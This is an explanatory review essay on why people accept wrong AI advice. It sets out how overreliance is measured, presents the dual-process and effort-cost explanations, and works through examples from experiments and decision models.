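# Why people accept wrong AI advice: unchecked intuition or the cost of checking

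## Overreliance on AI advice and the puzzle it poses

Overreliance on AI means accepting advice from an AI system when the advice is wrong. A doctor who records a mistaken diagnosis because a program suggested it has overrelied, and so has a student who copies a false date from a chatbot into an essay. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that this requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

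Most of what researchers know about overreliance comes from experiments in which people answer questions with an AI's suggestion in front of them. People in these experiments repeatedly adopt wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that people accept the advice quickly and intuitively, without ever starting to think carefully about it. Others hold that people find checking the advice not worth the effort.

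### Measuring reliance

Suppose a person answers 20 questions with an AI's help. The AI is wrong on 4 of them, and the person accepts 3 of those 4 wrong answers. The overreliance rate is 3 divided by 4, or 75%. This rate excludes the 16 questions the AI got right, because accepting a right answer is not overreliance. The underreliance rate is the share of those 16 right answers that the person rejects, so rejecting 2 gives a rate of 12.5%.

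A person can have a high overreliance rate and still score well. The person in the example gets at most 15 answers right, while someone who copied the AI every time would get 16 right with an overreliance rate of 100%. Copying every answer raises a person's score whenever the AI is more accurate than they are, so total accuracy is a poor guide to whether people catch errors.

The 75% should also be compared with a baseline, because people can match a wrong AI by accident. Someone who ignores the AI and guesses will pick its wrong answer on average on 2 of the 4 questions if each has two options, and on 1 of the 4 if each has four. A rate of 75% is therefore much stronger evidence of reliance on a four-option test than on a two-option test. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, chose a task with four possible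 answers for this reason.

When a question has only two options, people can match the AI's wrong answer through an honest mistake as well as by guessing, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If people get 85% of such questions right by themselves, they will match about 15% of the AI's wrong answers without having seen any of them, and more if the AI tends to fail on hard questions.

One remedy is to ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and allow a change. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several measures of this kind. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct first answer when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches from a wrong first answer when the AI is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased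 AI* (2025) treats these two ratios as separate dimensions of appropriate reliance. Both are needed because a person who always switches scores perfectly on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

In the invented example, suppose the person's first answer was right on three of the four questions the AI got wrong. The person kept one of those answers and switched to the AI's answer on the other two. On the fourth question, the person had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI. The overreliance rate is still 75%, but the AI's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only two cases, and relative self-reliance is one third. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) makes this comparison part of its definition of overreliance, which is trusting an AI that does worse than the person would have done alone.

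For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a graded measure called the weight of advice, which is the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance.

Asking for a first answer, however, changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because it makes people think about the question before the advice arrives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used this step in *To Trust or to Think* as a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision. Rates from experiments that ask for a first answer are therefore not directly comparable with rates from experiments that show the AI's answer immediately. Here "overreliance rate" always means the simple share of wrong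 AI answers that a person adopts.

### Explanations that did not help

The dispute over the causes of overreliance began when explanations did not reduce it as much as researchers had hoped. Around 2020, many researchers expected to cure overreliance by showing people how or why the AI reached its answer. For example, a program that judged a review to be favourable might highlight the words that most influenced its judgment. A reader who saw that the program had relied on an irrelevant phrase would then know to reject the judgment.

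In early studies, people who saw explanations often scored higher, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people it advised. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they scored 51% alone and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI by itself scored 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, whether or not it helps them catch any of its errors.

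Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as good as the people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In a pilot, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. For the reviews, workers earned five cents for each right answer and at least 50 cents extra if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

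Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews were highlighted phrases that supported either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers, while those for the LSAT questions were short written arguments. The AI was a text classifier that predated chatbots. No automatic method of the time could write a reasonable argument about an LSAT question, so the researchers wrote the arguments themselves.

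The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Phrases highlighted by a human expert also didn't help, so poor explanation quality is unlikely to be the reason.

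Bansal and colleagues analyzed the questions the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

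The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer there raised accuracy by 5% on the questions the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task, so participants learned to discount it. In line with this, about 30% of those whose comments the researchers analysed said they had mostly ignored the AI on the book reviews, compared with 11% on the LSAT questions.

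The split results come from few questions. The AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews and 7 of the 20 LSAT questions, and different errors might have produced a somewhat different pattern, as the book reviews did. But in 2021 Buçinca and colleagues cited several other studies in which people who received a bad suggestion with an explanation still made worse decisions, on average, than people without any AI.

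The puzzle is that many participants adopted the AI's wrong answer even though they were able to do the task, stood to gain money by doing it well, and could see on the screen the information they needed to catch the error.

### Two rival explanations

According to the dual-process account, people accept wrong AI advice because they never start checking it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom evaluate each suggestion on its merits. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow a rule of thumb based on it, without engaging in slower, analytical thinking. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice then helps little, because people do not check the explanation for faults. It can even increase overreliance, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. On this view, the way to reduce overreliance is to interrupt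 people's quick acceptance of the advice.

One explanation for overreliance is that people could check AI advice but often decide it isn't worth the effort. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, though not necessarily consciously. In this view, early AI explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they saved so little work. To check a written argument about a passage, a reader must read the passage, and by then might as well answer the question unaided. If this is correct, overreliance should fall when checking takes less effort or a right answer is worth more.

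The results of Bansal and colleagues fit both explanations. One participant on the beer reviews began by reading each text, got several wrong, and then "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name). The participant could have been following a rule of thumb instead of thinking, or could equally have made a reasonable judgment that reading the texts didn't help enough to justify the effort. Among the participants who mentioned using the highlights, more than a quarter said they used them to get through the reviews faster, which also fits both explanations.

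### Roots in research on automation

Both ideas are older than the AI systems in these experiments. From the 1980s onward, as computers took over more of the work in cockpits and control rooms, psychologists asked why trained operators missed faults that their instruments plainly showed. The terms "automation bias" and "automation complacency" came out of that work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. Automation complacency is the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough.

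In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, people follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Overreliance on AI advice, as the experiments above measure it, is a commission error.

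*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, an overreliance rate of about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

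An inflated opinion of the aid probably does not explain the errors, since its instructions were correct 94% of the time and the students' average estimate was about 82%. Relying heavily on the aid was also not a bad policy overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. Skitka then asked whether people who commit such errors fail to look at the other instruments, or look at them and discount what they see. The present dispute is also about whether people who do not look have failed to think or have decided that checking is not worth the effort.

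Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together the research on complacency and bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This fits either explanation, because people's attention may drift from the machine without their noticing, or they may direct it to tasks where it is more useful.

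Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued for the second possibility. An operator who looks at a machine only from time to time will miss some faults, but if the machine hardly ever fails, this can still be the best policy. Suppose that a machine errs once in 1,000 uses, that each check takes a minute, and that a missed error takes five hours to repair. Each check then takes one minute and saves 0.3 minutes on average, so an operator who never checks is acting sensibly, but will still miss an error sooner or later. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency unless the operator looked less often than the best policy required. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a passage from 2000 in which Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

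Researchers who have modelled the problem disagree about the best policy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention during a simulated flight, and finds that the optimal rate of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. If that is right, an operator who relaxes because the machine has a good record is making a mistake after all. Whether sparse checking counts as a lapse depends on how heavily one penalizes looking and missing a fault.

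## The dual-process explanation: intuition that goes unchecked

Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways. One, often called System 1, is fast, automatic and intuitive. The other, System 2, is slow, effortful and analytical. Psychologists have worked on such theories since the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them widely known. The many current theories disagree about how intuition and analysis work together.

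The dual-process explanation of overreliance is based on the "default-interventionist" version of dual-process theory, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe and defend in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. In this version, a person facing a problem first gets a quick intuitive answer with little effort, and this answer is the default. The person may then think analytically and replace it, but often does not. Kahneman held a similar view. Other theorists believe that intuition and analysis start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then always have to wait for the slow one. They add that working memory, where people hold and manipulate information, is too limited to use on every problem.

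People who are confident in an intuitive answer spend less time rethinking it and are less likely to change it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. People also differ in how well they reason and how inclined they are to do so. Psychologists measure this inclination with scales such as need for cognition, which covers how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Evans and Stanovich expect people to act on intuition most of the time, and to analyse a problem only when it is hard or new enough and they care enough about it.

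### The bat and the ball

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, is a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The question is how much the ball costs.

The ball costs 5 cents. If its price in dollars is *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

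On the default-interventionist account, people solving the bat-and-ball puzzle split $1.10 into a dollar and 10 cents without effort, and they don't test the result because it feels right. Almost any adult could expose the mistake with a single addition. This makes the puzzle a good case for the dual-process view, because someone who weighed the effort of checking against its benefit would surely do one addition, unless they already felt certain of the answer.

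The better evidence for two kinds of thinking comes from experiments that make analysis harder, since a wrong answer to one puzzle cannot show that there are two. Evans and two colleagues published experiments in 1983 in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, and 71% of participants accepted arguments of this type. Only 10% accepted arguments of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion, such as that some millionaires are not rich.

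Later researchers gave people such arguments under time pressure, or while they had to remember something else. Accuracy fell, and people relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more and relied less on belief. Evans and Stanovich take this as evidence that people judge a conclusion by its believability by default, and need working memory to override that judgment.

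### From puzzles to AI advice

Dual-process theory needs a further step to explain why people accept wrong answers from an AI, because the wrong answer in the bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the person's own intuition.

To use explanations as designers intend, people would have to think analytically about every suggestion. People dislike that much effort, so Buçinca and colleagues think it more likely that they rely on their general impression of the AI's competence.

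This resembles what Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution, in which people judge something easy in place of something hard. Judging whether the AI is generally good is easier than judging whether a particular answer is right, and a person can do it once and apply the result to every suggestion.

A general rule of this kind cannot separate good advice from bad. Suppose someone trusts an AI enough to accept 80% of its suggestions, regardless of their content. On average, that person will accept 80% of the wrong suggestions (overreliance) and reject 20% of the right ones (underreliance). Anything that improves the person's opinion of the AI will increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. According to Buçinca and colleagues, the mere presence of an explanation can do this.

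The evidence for that last step is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people agree with the AI more often on two of the three tasks, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations could have this effect by improving people's general opinion of the AI, but also by being persuasive. A participant could think analytically about a well-written case for a wrong LSAT answer and still be convinced by it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare real explanations with text that only looks like an explanation.

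Buçinca and colleagues propose a remedy from medicine. Many diagnostic errors happen when doctors have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly, and hospitals have tried checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider. Buçinca and colleagues found that similar interruptions reduced overreliance on AI advice in their experiment but did not eliminate it. They don't regard intuition as bad in general, since experts rely on patterns learned from long experience, but experts make intuitive errors too.

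Effort is therefore also part of the dual-process explanation. Buçinca and colleagues describe analytical thinking as "slower and costlier in terms of effort", and they want designers to increase people's motivation to think. In their account, a general dislike of effort leads people to adopt a rule of thumb, which they apply without considering whether a particular suggestion deserves a check, whereas in the effort-cost explanation people do consider this and decide against checking.

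### The AI as a third system

Dual-process theories assume that all of a person's thinking takes place in the brain. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that this no longer describes how people reach their answers. Their Tri-System Theory adds a System 3, which is reasoning that takes place in an AI.

Shaw and Nave mainly distinguish cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. In offloading, a person hands part of a task to a tool for a purpose and keeps reasoning, as with a calculator. In surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave describe several routes to an answer, and the bat-and-ball puzzle can illustrate the main ones.

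| Route | What a person does with the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Answers "10 cents" at once |
| Deliberation | Doubts "10 cents", does the sum and answers "5 cents" |
| Cognitive offloading | Asks the AI, tests its answer against the prices and then decides |
| Cognitive surrender | Glances at the puzzle, asks the AI and adopts its answer untested |
| Autopilot | Passes the puzzle to the AI and copies the answer without taking the puzzle in |

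Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more common when people are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI highly. They attribute surrender to the fluency and confidence of AI answers, which lead people to treat the answers as authoritative and feel less of the doubt that would normally make them think again.

Shaw and Nave also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself may be the best thing to do. This is in tension with their description of surrender as an "uncritical abdication of reasoning". Both can be true of someone who copies a good AI without thinking and scores well as a result. But another person may stop checking because they have compared the AI's record with their own and concluded that the AI does better. This is strategic delegation, which is how Shaw and Nave define offloading,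 but on any single question this person behaves exactly like someone who has surrendered.

Shaw and Nave's scoring does not separate the two people either. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give wrong answers to some questions. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender when a participant consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, and as offloading when the participant consulted it but rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one. The scores are based only on people's answers, so how much thought went into an answer is a guess. A participant who studied the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and one who dismissed its answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded.

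A third system probably explains nothing about overreliance that the first two do not. System 3 is the AI itself, which produces answers outside the user's head, but this does not explain why the user accepts a wrong one. Shaw and Nave explain that with Systems 1 and 2, arguing that the user feels no doubt and so never starts to analyse. Default-interventionist theory already contains that step. The distinction between offloading and surrender also depends on whether System 2 is active.

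A confident friend or a misprinted answer key might mislead people in the same way. The case for a separate system would be stronger if people handled an AI's answers differently from a human adviser's. Shaw and Nave compared people who had an AI with people who had no adviser, so their experiments can't show whether they do. Shaw and Nave do include in their theory something that older ones leave out, that people can now ask for an answer before forming their own.

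### Do the two systems exist?

Textbooks describe System 1 as fast, unconscious, automatic and effortless, and System 2 as slow, conscious, controlled and effortful. In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that these features do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control are correlated, and that there are good reasons to think they are not.

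One of their examples, which the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes, is the bat-and-ball puzzle. The answer "10 cents" is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has found a way to make people think of a different wrong number first. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone trying to solve the puzzle, so the same thought has one feature from each list.

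Evans and Stanovich accept much of this criticism. They now write about Type 1 and Type 2 processes because the names System 1 and System 2 wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. They define the types by only a few features. Type 1 processes run by themselves once triggered. Type 2 processes need working memory and let people reason about imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Other features, such as speed, usually accompany one type or the other but don't have to.

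In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues reply to Melnikoff and Bargh that a dual-process theory can rest on a single distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quote recent passages in which the same psychologists still list the features together. They are right that the theory needs some correlations, but Evans and Stanovich do predict some under stated conditions, and a theory can survive imperfect ones.

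If speed does not define intuition, a person who accepts an AI suggestion within two seconds may still have thought about it. Evans and Stanovich themselves list the inference that fast thinking must be intuitive among the common fallacies about dual-process theory, and they note that analytical thinking can be quick and casual. Researchers therefore need more than response times to show that people never started to analyse the advice.

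Other critics believe that a single process, used with varying effort, could account for everything. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) contends that the default-interventionist model closely resembles a single-process theory. In defense of two processes, Evans and Stanovich cite the belief experiments, in which people under pressure tended toward one particular error, and brain-imaging studies in which different regions were active when people answered from logic and when they answered from belief. If the critics are right, not thinking differs only in degree from judging that more thought isn't worth the effort.

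### When intuition is right

De Neys (2023) raises a different challenge in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, which reviews experiments that ask people for two answers to the same problem. People give the first answer immediately, often while also holding something in memory, which leaves them little chance to analyse. They then take as long as they like over the second. People who finish with the right answer to puzzles of this kind, such as "5 cents", have usually given it the first time. On the traditional account, they should have started with "10 cents" and corrected it.

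Other results are consistent with this. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of reasoning tasks only from 62% to 52%. People who fall for a trap in a problem also often take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version without the trap, which suggests they sense a difficulty but don't resolve it.

De Neys also sees a gap in the theory's logic. People are supposed to start analysing when their intuitive answer conflicts with the analytical one, but they don't have the analytical answer until they have done the analysis, so they can't use it to decide whether to start. Some theorists proposed a separate monitoring process, which they too called System 3, though it is unrelated to AI. This process would have the same problem, because it would have no analytical answer to compare with the intuitive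 one.

His solution is that the conflict arises between two intuitions. With practice, people come to know intuitively much that once took effort, so the right answer and the tempting one may both come to mind. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which De Neys writes as I₁ and I₂. The person's uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

When two different answers are about equally strong, U is close to 1. People start to analyse when U rises above a threshold and stop when it falls below it.

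The formula can also be applied to AI advice. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the AI's wrong answer, backed by the person's trust in the AI, has a strength of 0.9. If the right answer also comes to mind, but only with a strength of 0.3, U is 0.4 and the person accepts the advice despite a slight doubt. If the right answer has a strength of 0.8, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. If the person has no answer of their own, U is only 0.1. On this version of the theory, people are most likely to overrely on AI when they see its answer before they have any idea of the right one.

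Commenting on De Neys's paper, Sherman and Klein (2023) ask whether a model with these additions is still simple enough and whether any result could prove it wrong. De Neys admits a related weakness in dual-process theories, which don't define how much time or mental load separates intuition from analysis. If people reason well under pressure, a defender of the traditional account can therefore always reply that the pressure was too weak to stop them from analysing.

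If an interruption fails to reduce overreliance, a defender of the dual-process explanation can similarly say that the interruption was too weak to make people analyse the advice. The failure counts against the explanation only if separate evidence shows that people analysed the advice and accepted it anyway.

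## The effort-cost explanation: checking that is not worth the trouble

The effort-cost explanation treats accepting AI advice as a choice about how hard to think. Researchers had studied such choices for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

In the 1970s and 1980s, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as flats with different rents, sizes and locations. A thorough strategy is to score every flat on every feature, weight the scores by importance and add them up. A quicker one is to take the flat that does best on the most important feature. They measured the effort each strategy takes by counting small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. In their computer simulations, quick strategies were sometimes nearly as accurate as the thorough one and took far fewer steps. People in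 experiments also switched to quicker strategies when they had many options to compare or little time. The researchers concluded that people trade accuracy against effort.

Around 1990, Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat found that when a computer took over some of the steps in a decision, people mostly did less work rather than using the saved effort to consider more information and decide better. But when a decision aid made a thorough strategy easier, people used that strategy more. The central principle of Vasconcelos and colleagues, adapted from this research, is that designers can influence how people decide by changing how much effort each way of deciding takes.

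Psychologists later measured the dislike of mental effort directly. In 2010 Wouter Kool, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks set simple tasks, but one made people switch between tasks more often, and most people came to prefer the other. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the brain decides how hard to concentrate by estimating the "expected value of control", which is the expected gain from concentrating minus the cost of the effort. If close attention gives someone a 90% chance of winning $10 and light attention a 60% chance, close attention is worth $3 more on average. The person will concentrate if the extra effort bothers them less than losing $3 would.

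### Three ways to use an AI's answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues first observe that people do not accept everything an AI offers. Few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, and most will correct a virtual assistant that gets their request wrong. Such cases would be hard to explain if overreliance were an unavoidable product of how people think.

In their framework, a person with an AI's answer in front of them can do the task alone, verify the answer (using the AI's explanation if there is one), or rely on the answer without checking. The person takes the option with the highest subjective utility, which is the value they place on it after weighing benefits such as money and professional pride against costs such as time and mental effort. People differ in how much they mind effort, so the framework predicts what people do on average. If one option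 becomes quicker, easier or more rewarding relative to the others, more people should choose it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues derive five predictions, which they tested with mazes:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone.
2. The easier an explanation is to understand, the lower overreliance is.
3. The more money a right answer earns, the lower overreliance is.
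4. The harder the task, the more people value an explanation.
5. The easier an explanation is to understand, the more people value the AI that gives it.

Under this framework, explanations that save little work, like the written arguments about LSAT passages, should make no difference. Another such explanation, from an experiment in which people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list took about as much work as judging the meal unaided.

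### A rule for when to check

A simple calculation makes the idea exact. Suppose a person believes that the AI is right with probability *p*, and that a right answer is worth *v* and a wrong one nothing. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is then worth *pv* on average. Checking costs *c*, and if the answer is wrong, the person catches and corrects the error with probability *d*. Checking is therefore worth *pv* + (1 − *p*)*dv* − *c*, which is more than accepting when

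(1 − *p*) × *d* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a person believes an AI is right 80% of the time, has a 90% chance of correcting any error by checking, and gets $0.50 for a right answer. A check then gains 0.2 × 0.9 × $0.50, or 9 cents, on average. If the person values time at $0.20 a minute, the check is worth making if it takes less than 27 seconds. If a right answer is worth only a cent, the limit is about half a second. Moray's argument about the machine that fails once in 1,000 uses is the same calculation, with five hours of repair at stake.

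The table gives the longest check worth making, in seconds, for the same chance of correcting an error and the same value of time.

| Believed accuracy of the AI | Right answer worth $0.50 | Worth $0.05 | Worth $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 6.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 98% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants earned five cents for each right answer on the beer reviews, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Leaving aside the bonus, and valuing time at $0.20 a minute, a check was worth about two seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a review.

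Checking an AI's answers is worth less as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a right answer is worth $0.50. A person who follows the rule will check an AI that is right 80% of the time, and will adopt only the 10% of its wrong answers that the check misses. The same person will not check an AI that is right 98% of the time, so they will adopt all of its wrong answers. The overreliance rate rises from 10% to 100%, but the person ends up with 2 wrong answers in every 100 either way.

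The rule supports the first prediction of Vasconcelos and colleagues, that explanations should help more on harder tasks, but only as long as the explanations stay quick to check. When a check is worth up to 27 seconds, a person who can solve a small maze in 10 seconds will check the AI's answer with or without an explanation. If a larger maze takes a minute to solve, the person will accept an answer without an explanation. But if the AI also highlights its path, and the person can trace that path in 15 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile. On a maze so large that tracing the path takes 40 seconds, the explanation makes no difference.

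### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that people never reject a right answer. If checking leads someone to replace 5% of right answers with wrong ones, it also loses an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × $0.50, or 2 cents, and the limit in the first example falls from 27 seconds to 21. Above 22.5%, the person does better not to check, even if checking takes no time.

The rule also takes the person's belief about the AI's accuracy as given. Someone who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will skip a 10-second check that was worth making. That choice is reasonable given the mistaken belief. The belief can last because people who don't check rarely discover errors. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this with people who see an answer's true quality only when they verify it, and otherwise get a vaguer and more flattering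 impression.

People can also believe that an AI is more reliable on some questions than on others. Someone who knows that an AI is weak at arithmetic should check its sums but not its spelling. A single figure for accuracy would make this behaviour look inconsistent.

Finally, deciding whether to check also takes time. When a check is worth half a second of someone's time, working out whether to make it would take longer than that. So people could only follow the rule approximately, through habits or a quick sense of what is worth the trouble.

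### Rational inattention

In the simple rule, a person either checks or does not. Rational inattention, a theory introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, is more flexible. People cannot attend to everything, so they choose what to find out about and how much, and they attend more to what matters more. Most models measure the cost of attention with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. In these models, thinking costs more when a person expects it to remove more uncertainty.

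Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply the theory to people who get help from a machine. The person faces a yes-or-no decision, a right decision is worth 1, and λ (lambda) is the price of attention. Boyacı and colleagues show that the person makes no effort at all if they start out more confident in one answer than

*e*^(1/λ) / (*e*^(1/λ) + 1)

A person whose confidence is below this level thinks until they reach it, then stops. If λ is 0.5, the level is 88%, so a person who begins 70% sure will think until they are 88% sure, while one who begins 90% sure will not think. Doubling the value of a right decision raises the level to 98%, as halving λ would.

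The same threshold can describe how people treat AI advice. If the advice alone makes a person more than 88% sure, they accept it immediately. If it leaves them 80% sure, they use it as a starting point for further thought. A person who accepts advice within a second may therefore be following the best policy available, given how much effort it takes them to think further.

The machine in the main model gives accurate but incomplete information that takes no effort to get. Suppose that 10% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease and that λ is 0.5. Without the machine, the doctor is 90% sure that each patient is healthy, so the doctor diagnoses nobody and misses the 10% who are ill. Now suppose the machine correctly rules out the disease in 80% of patients, and half of the remaining 20% have it. The doctor examines these patients carefully and gets 88% of them right. Errors fall from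 10% of all patients to about 2.4%. But the doctor works harder, and half of the errors are now healthy patients diagnosed as ill, a mistake the doctor never made without the machine.

This example fits the general results in *Human and Machine*, which proves that such a machine always improves overall accuracy, though it can make some kinds of error more common. The machine can also increase the effort people make. Under rational inattention, people may therefore think more with an AI than without one if its advice makes them unsure about a question they had nearly settled.

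### When advice leaves a rational person worse off

Whether advice can hurt people who are free to ignore it depends on what counts as being worse off. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) distinguish the quality of a person's decisions from what the person gains after subtracting the effort of finding things out. They assume that the person understands how reliable the advice is and can look for more information after receiving it.

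Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "ill" and "healthy", but it can when there are three. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment gains 3 points for the 10% of patients who are severely ill and 1 point for the 30% who are at low risk, but it loses 3 points for the 60% who have a condition that makes it harmful.

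Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The decisions gain an average of 0.364 points per patient and the investigation takes 0.244 points of effort, for a net gain of 0.120. Then an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients, which gains 0.300 points when averaged over all patients. Treatment would harm two thirds of the others and help one third only a little, so telling them apart is no longer worth the effort and the doctor treats none of them. The quality of the decisions falls by 17.6%, but the doctor's net gain rises from 0.120 points to 0.300 because the doctor no longer makes any effort.

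The doctor is better off, but the low-risk patients are worse off. This is not overreliance, because the AI's advice is never wrong. The patients are harmed because the doctor gives up an investigation that would have found something else. When Chen and colleagues measure the cost of information with Shannon entropy, advice always leaves the person better off overall. With another measure of cost, they find a case in which advice lowers both the quality of the decision and the person's overall gain. This can happen because the cost of information depends on what a person already believes, and people in this model cannot choose to forget what the AI told them.

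Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions, because people take in the advice and stop looking for anything else. This is compatible with the second prediction of Vasconcelos and colleagues, that easier explanations reduce overreliance, because that prediction concerns explanations that make errors easier to find. A designer who makes an AI's answers clearer could be helping people find errors or only making the advice easier to absorb.

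Simpler advice can still be better for people with little attention to spare, according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026). Suppose an AI reports a 30% chance of disease, and missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, but the doctor has to work this out. An AI that recommends treatment outright spares the doctor the calculation. Gans finds that probabilities are generally more useful to people who can process them without effort, but that a recommendation can be more useful when processing them takes enough effort.

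Conflicts of interest between workers and employers cause a more familiar kind of harm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. Its "verification surplus" is a more detailed form of the checking rule. It splits the chance of correcting an error into the chance of noticing it and the chance of then doing the task right, and it includes the effort of redoing the task. Workers in the model also choose how thoroughly to check, and each further bit of effort catches fewer additional errors.

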